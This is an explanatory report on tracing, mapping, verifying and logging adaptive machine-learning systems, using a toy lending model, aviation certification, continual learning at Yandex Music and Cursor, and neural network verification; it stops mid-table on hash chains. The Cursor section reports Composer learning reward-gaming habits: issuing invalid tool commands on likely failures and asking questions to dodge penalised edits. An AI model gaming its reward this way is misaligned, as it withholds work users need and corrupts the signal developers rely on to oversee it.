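# Tracing what adaptive learning software does: what can be mapped, logged, audited and explained

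## What does it mean to trace a program, and what changes when the program learns?

Traceability is the ability to follow a program's behaviour back to the line of code, stored number, item of data, input or setting that caused it. Engineers need it to repair faults, and regulators of aircraft and cars demand it before they accept software that could kill someone. Software written by hand can be traced well because a person chose every rule in it. An adaptive system is harder to trace because its behaviour comes from learning on data and changes when the system learns again, either during use or through an update from the developer. Music recommenders, advertising systems, chatbots and coding assistants are adaptive systems in this sense.

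### How engineers trace ordinary software

The strictest tracing practice comes from safety-critical industries. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the practice set out in the standards for aircraft and car software. Every document delivered with the software is an artifact, including requirements, source code, test results and plans. A trace is an explicit link between two artifacts, and it can be simple. For example, an engineer labels a requirement REQ_123, writes a function that fulfils it, and types the label in a comment above the function. If a requirement is too general to code from, engineers first break it into low-level requirements, which the aviation standard DO-178C defines as ones a programmer can implement "without further information". Tests then check the code against the requirements at both levels.

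Following the links in each direction catches a different mistake. Code that leads back to no requirement may be superfluous or add a function nobody wanted, while a requirement that leads to no code usually means that someone forgot to implement it. Aravantinos and Diehl regard a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument that the code is justified, useful largely because it forces engineers to think about the justification.

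Requirement links describe the program as designed. Engineers keep other records of what happens later. A version history shows who changed which line, when and for what stated reason, and lets anyone rebuild an earlier release. An execution trace lists the steps the program took on one run. A log is a time-stamped record of what the system received, did and returned. When a customer complains, an engineer can find the request in the log, run it again on the same version, follow the execution trace to the line that produced the wrong answer, and look up who wrote that line in the version history. The comment above the line leads to the requirement. The engineer can trace the answer this way because the rule that produced it is written in that line of code.

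### Weights, and one step of learning

In a system that learns, the rule is stored as numbers. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, describes the most common design, the neural network. Many simple units pass signals to each other, and each connection has a weight, a number that controls how strongly one unit influences the next. The weights start out random, and the network learns as training adjusts them until its outputs are useful. The code that multiplies signals by weights and adds up the results does not change. Aravantinos and Diehl also note in a footnote that training changes values in memory but not the code.

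In a single step of learning, the model computes an output for one example, and a formula called the loss function measures how far that output is from the desired one. The learning algorithm then moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate.

A lender with a very small model shows the consequences. The program has one weight for income and one for debt, and it approves an applicant if

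0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt > 0.

Applicant A has an income of 2 and a debt of 1, in whatever units the lender uses. A scores 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the program approves the loan. Applicant B, with an income of 3 and a debt of 1, scores 0.6 and also gets a loan, but then defaults. The lender feeds this outcome back to the model as a target of −1 (a repaid loan would count as +1). A standard learning rule, least mean squares, adds to each weight

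learning rate × (target − score) × input.

The target minus B's score is −1 − 0.6 = −1.6. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on income becomes 0.4 + 0.1 × (−1.6) × 3 = −0.08, and the weight on debt becomes −0.6 + 0.1 × (−1.6) × 1 = −0.76. When A applies again with the same figures, A's score is −0.16 − 0.76 = −0.92, and the program refuses the application.

The code has not changed, so the version history has no new entry. The execution trace shows the same two multiplications and the same comparison, but ends in the other branch. Any test that the program multiplies and compares correctly still passes. A has not changed either, and was refused because a stranger defaulted. As a side effect, the update made the weight on income negative, so a higher income now lowers the score and no applicant with an income can get a loan. A real lender would train on many examples with a far smaller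 learning rate, so one default would not do this much damage, but the mechanism would be the same. Because all learning changes the same weights, new learning can overwrite old. In neural networks this effect can be severe enough that researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

### Learned systems and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024 according to an FAA briefing (2024), distinguishes "learned" AI from "learning" AI. Learned AI is a frozen model, trained beforehand, whose weights do not change while it is in use. Learning AI is a continually learning model, which keeps changing in the operating environment. According to the agency, engineers can check a learned system before release and check every later version in the same way. They cannot qualify each version of a learning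 system, so the safety case has to cover the learning process itself.

The chain from requirement to code breaks in both cases, and the FAA describes the break in learned systems without considering whether they change later. In conventional engineering, a designer derives each lower-level requirement from the one above and can explain the step. With a learned system, the FAA writes, "those links are broken". The weights replace the low-level requirements, and no designer derived them. The agency's example is a large neural network with thousands of weights, each doing basic arithmetic that nobody can connect to a higher-level requirement. Engineers can still trace the chip and software that run the network to the network's definition, but they cannot trace that definition to the requirements above it.

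More diligent engineering would probably not restore the link. Aravantinos and Diehl argue that if people could divide a task such as recognising pedestrians into subproblems precise enough to program, they would program them. People turn to neural networks where that has failed, as it did for decades in computer vision. The low-level requirements are therefore missing more because of the task than because of the technology. As a substitute, Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing what goes into training: the data, the network's architecture, and a "learning configuration" that includes the loss function, the random seeds and the versions of software and hardware. Together these should determine the weights uniquely. The proposal assumes a dataset that never changes, and they concede that most real cases in autonomous driving do not fit that assumption because developers keep collecting data.

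Testers of a learned program also lose the use of structural coverage, the share of the code that tests have exercised. In conventional software, any code that no test has reached is a warning. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter makers and an avionics company, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons of a network to some degree. One test case can therefore give 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing about how the network handles other inputs. The same is true of the lender's model, where a single application uses both weights.

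### How systems change after release

Everything so far would apply even to a model that never changed again. But products built on models change in several ways, some of which don't alter the model's weights.

The most familiar way for a program to learn is scheduled retraining. The developer collects new data, trains a new version, tests it and replaces the old one with it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this cycle for today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Between releases, these models learn nothing from their users. For example, Transformer notes that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Retraining does not have to change every weight. In low-rank adaptation, a popular method, developers keep the existing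 weights frozen and train a small set of extra ones.

When a company rents a model from a supplier, the supplier does the retraining. The company's own code contains only the model's name, and the supplier decides what that name refers to. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), OpenAI moved the name "chat-latest" to a new snapshot on 7 October 2026 and again on 24 November, and it intends to keep updating the model behind the name. OpenAI announces these changes and recommends other models for production use, but nothing changes in the customer's own code or version history. Anthropic promises that, for its models from the 4.6 generation onward, each name refers to one fixed snapshot, whose weights and configuration it does not update, and that a new version gets a new name. Some short names for its earlier models still move to the most recent snapshot, so a customer's exposure to this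 kind of change can depend on which name its code uses.

Memory and retrieved documents change a program's behaviour without any learning in the strict sense. When a chatbot recalls a user's name, the product has stored a note in a separate database and added it to the model's input. Retrieved documents work similarly. If the lender's program looked up A's debt in a credit file and someone corrected the file, A's score would change but both weights would stay the same. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative stresses that this difference affects repairs. An operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from weights.

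Developers also edit the standing instructions that accompany each user's message, and the software around the model, often called a harness. On the day it moved "chat-latest", OpenAI released healthcare configurations that combine some of its models with a harness for clinical questions and a dedicated index of medical sources for web search. These products can give different answers from the plain model even though the weights are the same. Instructions and harness code are text, so developers can easily record edits to them with version control, but this doesn't make the effects of those edits easier to predict.

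Learning in use is routine in recommendation and advertising. *Optimizing Effective Training Time for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, reports that large recommendation and ranking models train continuously on fresh user interactions. The reason is commercial, since people's behaviour shifts and a model that is not updated gets worse. Meta's largest advertising models train on tens of billions of examples a day.

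The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes one such loop at the music service Yandex Music, which tested Sona, a model that picks songs, on live smart-speaker listeners. A processing system groups plays, skips and likes into sessions, waiting at least 15 minutes before it closes one. It then joins each session to the log entry written at the time of the recommendation, so that the model trains on the same listening history it had when it made that recommendation. A trainer updates the weights, and the machines that serve listeners fetch the new ones every 10 minutes. The median delay between a listener's action and the use of a model trained on it is 45 minutes, so a song skipped at noon will typically have affected the weights used for everyone in the test by about 12:45.

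Technically, each copy of Sona's weights is frozen for the ten minutes it is in service. There is no sharp line between fast retraining and learning in use, and for the FAA's purposes the important difference is whether anyone checks each version before it reaches users. Yandex's description of the loop includes filters on the incoming data, for example against fraud and bots, but no test of the new weights before they are deployed.

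Language models have mostly stayed out of this practice. The code editor Cursor is an exception, and its developers have published two accounts of training on live feedback. The earlier one, from September 2025, concerns Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, report that Tab handled over 400 million requests a day and that they trained it on which suggestions users accepted. The method is reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more frequent if they earned a high score, or reward, and less frequent if they earned a low one. In their simplified example an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

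0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

so training favours showing it only when p is above one in four. The calculation is valid only for data that the current version of the model has produced, and this is why Cursor released new versions so quickly. Releasing a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher.

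By March 2026 Cursor was doing the same with Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe one cycle, which takes about five hours, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They collect billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from users' sessions with the current checkpoint and turn the users' responses into rewards. They then compute an adjustment to all the weights, test the new version for regressions, and release it if the results are good. Because of the tests, Composer resembles the FAA's learned AI with very frequent updates, while Sona is closer to learning AI.

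Composer also learned two habits that its developers did not want. It issued invalid commands to tools such as a file reader on tasks it was likely to fail, because the developers had been discarding those examples from training and so never penalised them. They fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not be penalised for code it had not written. The rate of edits fell until monitoring revealed the trend and the team changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such faults are easier to catch in live training than in simulated training, because real users trying to get work done are harder to satisfy than a benchmark. Their argument assumes, as they state, that the reward captures what users want, but in both of these cases it did not.

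Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reported on 30 November that Cursor is now Grok Build. Both posts predate the change, so they are evidence of what Cursor did up to March 2026, not of what Grok Build does now. They are still relevant to how soon the problem arises. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative explained continual learning through an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. It judged that frontier models did not yet learn this way at scale. Four months earlier, Cursor had described something close to this assistant, updated in batches an hour or two apart.

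### Four questions in one demand

Someone who wants to "trace the code at all times" in systems like these is asking for several things. The lender's model is small enough that all of them are possible.

| Question | Answer for the lender | What one needs to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| What did it do? | It refused A, with a score of −0.92. | A log of inputs and outputs |
| Why did it do that? | Income contributed −0.16 to the score and debt −0.76. | The weights in force at that moment |
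| How did it come to be that way? | B's default moved both weights. | The earlier weights, the training examples in order, and the learning rate |
| What would it do next? | It would refuse everyone with an income, until the weights move again. | The current weights, and outcomes that nobody knows yet |

Answering one question does not answer the next. Someone reading a log with A's figures and the word "refused" cannot tell why A was refused unless the log also identifies the weights. The weights explain the score, but the reader cannot tell from the numbers −0.08 and −0.76 that a default by B produced them. At Cursor, monitoring revealed that Composer was making fewer edits, and the reward formula explained how the habit had arisen, but neither would explain why Composer asked a question in one particular conversation.

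The history has to include the order of events, because the same events in a different order can lead to a different decision. Suppose A repays the original loan, which gives the model a target of +1. If A repays after B defaults, the weights move to 0.304 and −0.568, and A's next application scores 0.04, just enough for approval. If A repays before B defaults, the weights end at −0.088 and −0.736, and A scores −0.912 and is refused.

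Whether the program's future decisions can be worked out in advance depends on whether it keeps learning. While the lender is frozen, anyone who can see its two negative weights can work out every decision it will ever make. Once learning resumes, its future decisions depend on which customers repay. Its decisions also affect what evidence it gets, because a lender that refuses every new applicant can learn only from loans it has already made.

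## Why can the behaviour of adaptive software not be mapped in full beforehand?

A full map of a program would let someone look up what it will do with any input before running it. The lender's model has such a map as long as it stays frozen. With its original weights, it approves an applicant exactly when income is more than one and a half times debt, and that rule covers every possible applicant. Nobody can produce a comparable map for a large model, or for one that keeps learning. There are several obstacles, and some are much weaker than they look.

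### The number of paths

Suppose a program makes 30 independent yes/no decisions. Each decision doubles the number of possible paths, so there are 2^30 paths, or about 1.07 billion. A computer that tests a billion paths a second would need about one second to test them all. With 300 decisions there are about 2 × 10^90 paths, and the same computer would need about 2 × 10^81 seconds, far longer than the age of the universe, which is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds.

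Many neural networks make such decisions in a component called a ReLU (rectified linear unit). A ReLU adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For any given input to the network, each unit is therefore either on or off. The list of units that are on is called the activation pattern, and it corresponds to a path through an ordinary program. As long as the pattern stays the same, the whole network computes a single linear formula, much like the lender's. A full map of the network could list every pattern, the inputs that produce it and its formula.

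In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network had 300 ReLUs, so in theory it could have about 2 × 10^90 patterns of active and inactive ReLUs.

Most of those patterns never occur. If two units receive only an applicant's income, and one switches on above 2 and the other above 5, no income turns on the second without the first, so only three of the four patterns are possible. Thirty units of this kind divide the range of incomes into 31 pieces, not 1.07 billion. Deeper layers can increase the number of pieces, because a unit there may switch on and off repeatedly as income rises.

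Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, investigated how much of the saving survives. They proved an upper bound on the average number of patterns in networks with random weights. Leaving out a constant and an adjustment for the volume of inputs considered, the bound is

N^d / d!

where N is the number of units and d the number of inputs. It does not depend on the number of layers. For a deep unit to switch many times, its total has to cross the threshold again and again, which takes either very steep slopes or very well coordinated ones, and training seldom finds these. Hanin and Rolnick then trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and counted the patterns on two-dimensional slices of the input space. With d = 2 the formula gives N²/2, or 1,800 for a network of 60 units. The counts started near the predicted value, dipped slightly,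 recovered and never grew exponentially. They stayed in the same range even when the networks had to memorise random data.

An ACAS Xu network has 300 units and five inputs, so the formula N^d/d! gives 300^5/120, or about 20 billion patterns. That is too many for a person to read, but a computer could work through them. This stops being feasible when there are many inputs. For a million units and 3,072 inputs, enough for a very small colour photograph, N^d/d! has about 9,000 digits. If a network has at least as many inputs as units, Hanin and Rolnick's bound goes back to 2^N.

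The number of possible inputs therefore makes it impossible to list every case for any sizeable network that reads images. It is a weaker argument against maps in general, because a map can describe behaviour without listing every case. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, and one short rule covers them all.

### Rice's theorem

Even if a short rule exists, Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits how well another program could find or check it. The theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. A semantic property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others do not. For any such non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property.

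The proof shows that a checker for such a property could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose someone had an algorithm that could determine, for any program, whether it approves applicant A. For any program P and any input, they could write a new program that runs P on that input, ignores the result, and then approves everyone. The new program approves A exactly when P stops, so they could use the checker to determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. The same construction works for any non-trivial property that a program which never stops lacks, if the step that approves everyone is replaced with a program that has the property. If a program that never stops has the property, the argument applies to the property's opposite.

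The theorem applies only to an algorithm that must handle every program. It is still possible to prove something about one particular program, as the rule about income and debt shows. It is also possible to build useful checkers that sometimes return "unknown", or that accept only programs written in a restricted form. Many programming languages use such restrictions to rule out certain errors.

A frozen network is also far simpler than the arbitrary programs that Rice's theorem concerns. For an input of fixed size, it performs a fixed number of operations and stops, and because computers store numbers with limited precision, it has only finitely many possible inputs. If the lender stores income and debt as 32-bit numbers, there are 2^64 combinations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Testing a billion a second would take almost 600 years, but the test would end with a complete answer, so Rice's theorem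 is hardly an obstacle for frozen models. It matters more for a coding assistant that writes and runs programs, because predicting what the assistant will eventually do can involve predicting what an arbitrary program will do.

### The difficulty of checking one property

A question with a guaranteed answer may still take too long to settle. Katz and colleagues considered whether a given ReLU network has any input that meets a set of linear conditions on its inputs and outputs. Engineers can describe a failure with such conditions. For ACAS Xu, the input conditions might place another aircraft directly ahead, and the output condition might be that the network advises "clear of conflict". If no input meets all the conditions, the failure cannot happen.

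Katz and colleagues showed that this problem is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it. But finding such an input, or establishing that there is none, is as hard in the worst case as a large family of problems for which no known method is always fast. One member of the family is a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, in which each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true. Writing 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

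1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

equals 1 if any of the three statements is true and 0 if none is. Since this is a single ReLU with some addition around it, a small network can count how many conditions a proposed solution meets. Whether its output can reach the total number of conditions is the same question as whether the puzzle has a solution.

This result describes the worst case, and verification tools often do much better by first working out the range of values each unit can take. Take a unit that computes max(0, 0.4 × income − 0.6 × debt), and suppose the question concerns incomes from 2 to 3 and debts from 0 to 1. The total is at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the unit is always on, and the tool can treat it as plain arithmetic. If incomes start at 1 instead, the total can be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.2, and the tool may have to examine "on" and "off" separately. Each split narrows the ranges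 of other units. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was enough to settle the rest.

In 2017 their program took about 110 hours to prove one property on 41 of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, and it ran out of time on the other four. The same networks and ten properties now form 186 tasks in an annual competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools settled all 186, with a limit of about two minutes per task. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. The competition also includes 100 random logic puzzles, with up to 100 variables each, that a researcher converted into networks. Four tools solved all of them, so the construction behind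 the hardness proof does not always produce hard problems.

The results vary widely with the network and the property:

| Network | Weights and other parameters | Property to settle | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | Rules about the advice across ranges of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Safety conditions at every point of a bounded state space | 12 of 12 |
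| Sentence filters | 4,000 | Same label throughout a box containing a sentence's paraphrases | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label when between one and all of the pixels change slightly | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label when every pixel changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 |

A network's size is evidently a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 has well over a thousand times as many parameters as the transformers, but each of its 18 tasks concerns small changes to one photograph. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLUs, and the designers of the transformer benchmark had removed the tasks that a simpler method could solve. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks. This result is hard to rely on because the designers had also removed the tasks with known counterexamples, so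 the benchmark would seldom expose a false proof. On other benchmarks, the organisers counted ten of ACT's answers as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN made one such error. Ladner and colleagues would eventually like to require tools to supply a proof when they report that a property holds, which would make these results easier to check.

Each sentence filter is a small network that sorts sentences into two classes, for example by whether they ask a chatbot if it is human. A successful check covers this network but not the separate language model that first converts each sentence into numbers. Even within this narrow scope, the required property failed in 662 of the 1,080 tasks.

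Certification covers even less of the behaviour of complete language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes tests on GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The tests checked whether the model's most likely next token stays the same under tiny changes to the numbers that represent the input. At a radius of 0.002, the method certified this for 40% of 50 samples. The method relies on a safety factor that the researchers set by experiment. A factor of 1.5 certified 54%, but they needed a factor of 2 to eliminate false certificates in their tests. The result is therefore good evidence about GPT-2 near those 50 inputs, but not a strict proof.

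Hardness is a serious obstacle to a full map, but not to proofs of selected properties. Each task in the competition concerns one question that someone could write as numerical conditions. No one knows how to write "gives sound medical advice" that way, and a full map would also have to answer questions nobody thought to ask.

### Entanglement and feedback loops

Engineers usually divide large programs into parts. If the parts interact only in known ways, an engineer can map each one separately and redo only the part that changes. This works badly for learned systems. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on experience at Google for their principle that "changing anything changes everything". If the typical values of one input to a model change, retraining can alter the weights on all the other inputs. Adding or removing an input,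 or adjusting a setting such as the learning rate, can have the same effect.

The lender's model shows this effect on a small scale. If the lender starts counting mortgages as debt before B defaults, B's debt rises from 1 to 2, and B's score becomes 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 2 = 0. After the default, the target is −1 and the learning rate is 0.1, as before. The income weight becomes 0.4 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.1, and the debt weight becomes −0.6 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.8. Under the old definition of debt, the same default moved the income weight to −0.08. Although the code connects income and debt only through the shared score, changing how the lender measures debt has changed whether a higher income helps or hurts an applicant.

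Sculley and colleagues offered the principle as an engineering observation, not a theorem. It means that the effects of a change can turn up anywhere, but they need not be large, and with a small learning rate most of them may be negligible. Engineers cannot tell from the change itself which effects are negligible, so they have to retrain the model and measure them.

Once a system is in use, its outputs can also affect its later training data. Sculley and colleagues call this a direct feedback loop. At Yandex Music, for example, Sona learns from whether people play or skip the songs it picked.

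The consequences are easy to calculate for a toy recommender with two equally good songs, each with one play so far. It recommends them in proportion to their past plays, and every listener plays whatever it recommends. The first listener is equally likely to get either song. If that listener gets song X, the next one gets X with a probability of two in three. After 98 listeners there have been 100 plays, and every division from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. By then each new play hardly changes the proportions, so a song that took an early lead will probably keep it. Someone with perfect knowledge of the code and the listeners could calculate these odds beforehand, but could not predict which song would end up with more plays.

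Feedback loops can also run through other systems. Sculley and colleagues describe a web page on which one model chooses products and another chooses reviews. Improving the product model changes what visitors click on, which changes the data for the review model, even though neither model receives anything directly from the other. They add that two investment companies' trading models could affect each other in the same way through the market. A full map of one company's model would then have to include the other company's model, which the first company's engineers have never seen.

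Feedback makes a system's behaviour harder to map in advance than entanglement does. An engineer can measure the effects of entanglement by retraining on existing data, but the data from a feedback loop do not exist until people have reacted to the system. Simulated users can stand in for real ones only as far as they behave like them.

### Steps without an explanation

Most of these difficulties disappear when a frozen model runs once on a known input. The computer carries out a definite sequence of operations, and engineers could record each one if they were willing to pay for the storage. That record would be a complete and correct account of how the model arrived at its output.

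It would also be nearly useless to a reader. GPT-2 performs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token it processes. A person checking one multiplication a second without stopping would need about four years for a single token. They would then know that the computer had multiplied correctly, but not why the model gave one word a higher probability than another.

The lender's arithmetic is easy to read partly because it is short, but mainly because each number has a meaning. The lender defined "income" and "debt" before training began, so "debt contributed −0.76" is an explanation. In a deep network, each unit combines the outputs of earlier units, and no designer decided what the result should stand for. Aravantinos and Diehl note that developers arrive at both ordinary code and trained networks by trial and error, but people can usually understand finished code without knowing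 its earlier versions. They add that the history of changes to a trained network is often the only way to understand why it turned out as it did.

This obstacle depends more on the reader and the available tools than on mathematics, so research may reduce it. Researchers already try to describe a model's computation in terms of features, which are directions in its activations that correspond to something a person can name. But any description short enough to read must leave out some of the arithmetic, and the omitted part may matter for an unusual input.

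### What learning in use adds

So far, apart from retraining and feedback, the model's weights have stayed the same. The output of a frozen model depends only on its weights w and the input x, so one can write it as f(w, x), and a full map has to cover every x. A continually learning model also has an update rule U, which turns the current weights and the latest training data into new weights:

w(next) = U(w(now), data).

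A map made beforehand then has to cover every input combined with every set of weights the model could reach. Those weights depend on the data the model receives, so the map has to cover every possible history of data. Suppose the lender could receive only four kinds of event: A repays, A defaults, B repays or B defaults. After 30 events there are 4^30 possible histories, about 1.15 × 10^18, and the order of events can affect the result. Some histories may lead to the same weights, but real customers also differ in far more than four ways.

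More computing power would allow more of the possible histories to be examined, but it cannot determine which one will happen, because that depends on what customers do. All the information that determines a frozen model's response to a given input is present on the day of release, even if nobody can extract it, whereas a continually learning model's response also depends on what it learns after release.

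Certification guidance often avoids the problem by assuming that the model does not learn in use. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), written for the FAA and the aviation industry, concentrates on frozen models and describes scheduled retraining for cases where developers want to use data from service.

Proofs can cover some learning in use if they apply to a whole range of weights. For example, a higher income cannot lower an applicant's score as long as the income weight is zero or more, which is true of infinitely many versions of the lender's model. This guarantee stopped applying when B's default moved the weight to −0.08, and a program could have detected the change by checking the weight's sign. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, can analyse networks whose weights vary within given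 limits. Another option is to repeat a proof after every update. For a network as small as those in ACAS Xu, α,β-CROWN often needs only a few seconds per property, which would be fast enough even for Sona's schedule of new weights every ten minutes. Both approaches protect chosen properties but do not allow anyone to predict all of the model's future decisions.

### Where mapping works

Some learned systems can be mapped in full, and the clearest example is a small decision tree, such as one used to assess loan applications. The answer to each yes/no question determines the next question, until the tree reaches a decision. A tree with thirty questions has only 31 possible endings, because each applicant's case follows a single branch, whereas thirty independent yes/no decisions in a row would give 1.07 billion paths. A loan officer could print the 31 rules, one for each ending, and check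 them for any that seem wrong. Training can produce a tree like this just as it produces weights, so learning from data does not by itself make a system impossible to map.

Linear models such as the lender's also have complete maps, since one formula covers every possible input. With thousands of input variables, the formula is still exact but harder to read, especially when the variables overlap. Retraining replaces a tree's rules or the numbers in a linear formula, so the map is valid only for the current version of the model. Making a new map takes little work, because the model and its map are practically the same thing.

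A table can map the full behaviour of a system with few enough possible inputs. ACAS Xu originally used a table of more than 2 gigabytes that listed advice for combinations of sensor readings. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks that were a possible replacement and needed less than 3 megabytes. Because the networks also accept all the values between the table's entries, engineers could no longer check them simply by going through a list. On one network, the verification program found an input for which the advice disagreed with the table.

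Narrow proofs recover part of what the table provided. Katz and colleagues proved that 42 of the networks never give the advice "clear of conflict" in a specified range of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. The proof covers every situation in that range, far more than anyone could test. It does not show whether the network will advise a left or right turn.

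## What can be recorded while the system runs, and how much does the record explain?

The operator of a large adaptive system can record what it does, even though nobody can list everything it will do in advance. Unlike a proof of one chosen property, a log can cover every case that occurs, including unexpected ones, if it contains the right details.

### What the record of one decision has to contain

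Suppose the lender puts a language model in front of its scoring program. This assistant reads an application, looks up the credit file, runs the scoring program and writes a letter. Applicant A receives a refusal and complains. An engineer needs nine items to reconstruct the decision.

| Item | Example | What stays unclear without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A's application, with an income of 2 and a debt of 1 | Whether A made a mistake on the form |
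| Checkpoint identifier | The exact versions of the assistant's and the scoring program's weights | Whether B's default had already changed the score |
| Settings | Temperature, maximum length | How much the output could vary |
| Random seed | 48213 | Which of the possible outputs to expect |
| Instructions | Version 12 of the assistant's standing instructions | Whether a recent edit played a part |
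| Retrieved documents | The credit file as it stood at that moment | Whether the file was wrong and someone has since corrected it |
| Tool calls and results | A request to the scoring program, which returned −0.92 | Whether the assistant misreported the score |
| Output | The letter | What A was told |
| Later human action | A loan officer confirmed the refusal two days later | Whether a person reviewed the case |

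The seed and the settings matter because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token and then draws one at random. Say the assistant gives "approve" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. Random numbers from 0 to 0.7 then produce "approve", and higher ones produce "refuse". If the seed yields 0.82, the assistant refuses. The temperature T changes the odds by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "approve" becomes

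0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58 ≈ 0.84,

and the same random number now produces an approval. An engineer who re-runs the request at the wrong temperature could conclude that A's complaint is baseless.

Some items are easy to record in a form that is useless later. A link to the credit file opens the current version, which may differ from the one the assistant read. A model name such as "chat-latest" refers to whichever snapshot the supplier currently offers. A company that rents its model usually cannot save the weights, so it can repeat a request only while the supplier keeps the snapshot it used available.

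In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) proposed a longer list of records for accident investigators. It adds the inputs and outputs of each part of the harness, the version of each tool, and the tool's state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Even these records can miss relevant facts. For example, if an agent works in a web browser, its log may consist of screenshots, which may not show that the user agreed to a data collection policy in an earlier session.

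### Saving the inputs or saving the computation

A fuller record would include the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing an input. Consider a model with 80 layers, and suppose the operator saves one vector of 8,192 numbers at each layer, with 2 bytes per number. Each token then takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 megabytes. A billion tokens take 1.3 petabytes, which is 1.3 million gigabytes. As text, at roughly four bytes per token, they take about 4 gigabytes. The activations would still not be complete, because each layer computes many more numbers than the one vector.

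Operators seldom need to save a model's activations. An operator who has kept the inputs, settings and weights can run the model again and recompute the activations for the few cases that matter. The results may differ slightly, for example because the chips add numbers in a different order. The software around the model also makes runs harder to reproduce. *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack* (Dvorackova, 2026) attributes the poor reproducibility of AI systems to changing data, configurations and policies as well as to the models.

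For a frozen model, recomputing on demand is clearly the cheaper choice. A model with 70 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and the operator has to save it once per release. A continually learning model needs a checkpoint for every version that has made decisions. If the operator saves one every hour, a year's worth comes to

8,760 × 140 gigabytes ≈ 1.2 petabytes.

The same space would hold the activations for about 940 million tokens. The space needed for checkpoints doesn't depend on how many people use the model, but the space needed for activations grows with every request. Cursor's Tab handled over 400 million requests a day. A service that busy would pass 940 million tokens within three days, even if each request were only one token long.

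Checkpoints need more storage when the model updates more often. If a model of this size got new weights every ten minutes, as at Yandex Music, its checkpoints would take up about 7.4 petabytes a year. Low-rank adaptation saves space because only the extra weights change between checkpoints. If they amount to 1% of the total, hourly checkpoints take up only about 12 terabytes a year. Another option is to save one checkpoint a day, along with the training data in the order it was used, and repeat the training when someone asks about a version in between. This works only if the repeated training produces the same weights.

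### Making changes to the record detectable

A log is weak evidence if its owner could have edited it before showing it to anyone. Hash chains are a common protection against this. A hash function turns a record of any length into a short fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on both its own record and the previous fingerprint.

A toy version for the lender starts with a fingerprint of 1. For each score, expressed in hundredths, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 7, adds the score and keeps the last two digits.

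| Record | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A approved, score 0.20 | 7 × 1 + 20 = 27 | 27 |
| 2. B approved, score 0.60 | 7 × 27 + 60 = 249 | 49 |
| 3. A refused, score −0.92 | 7 × 49 − 92 = 251 | 51 |

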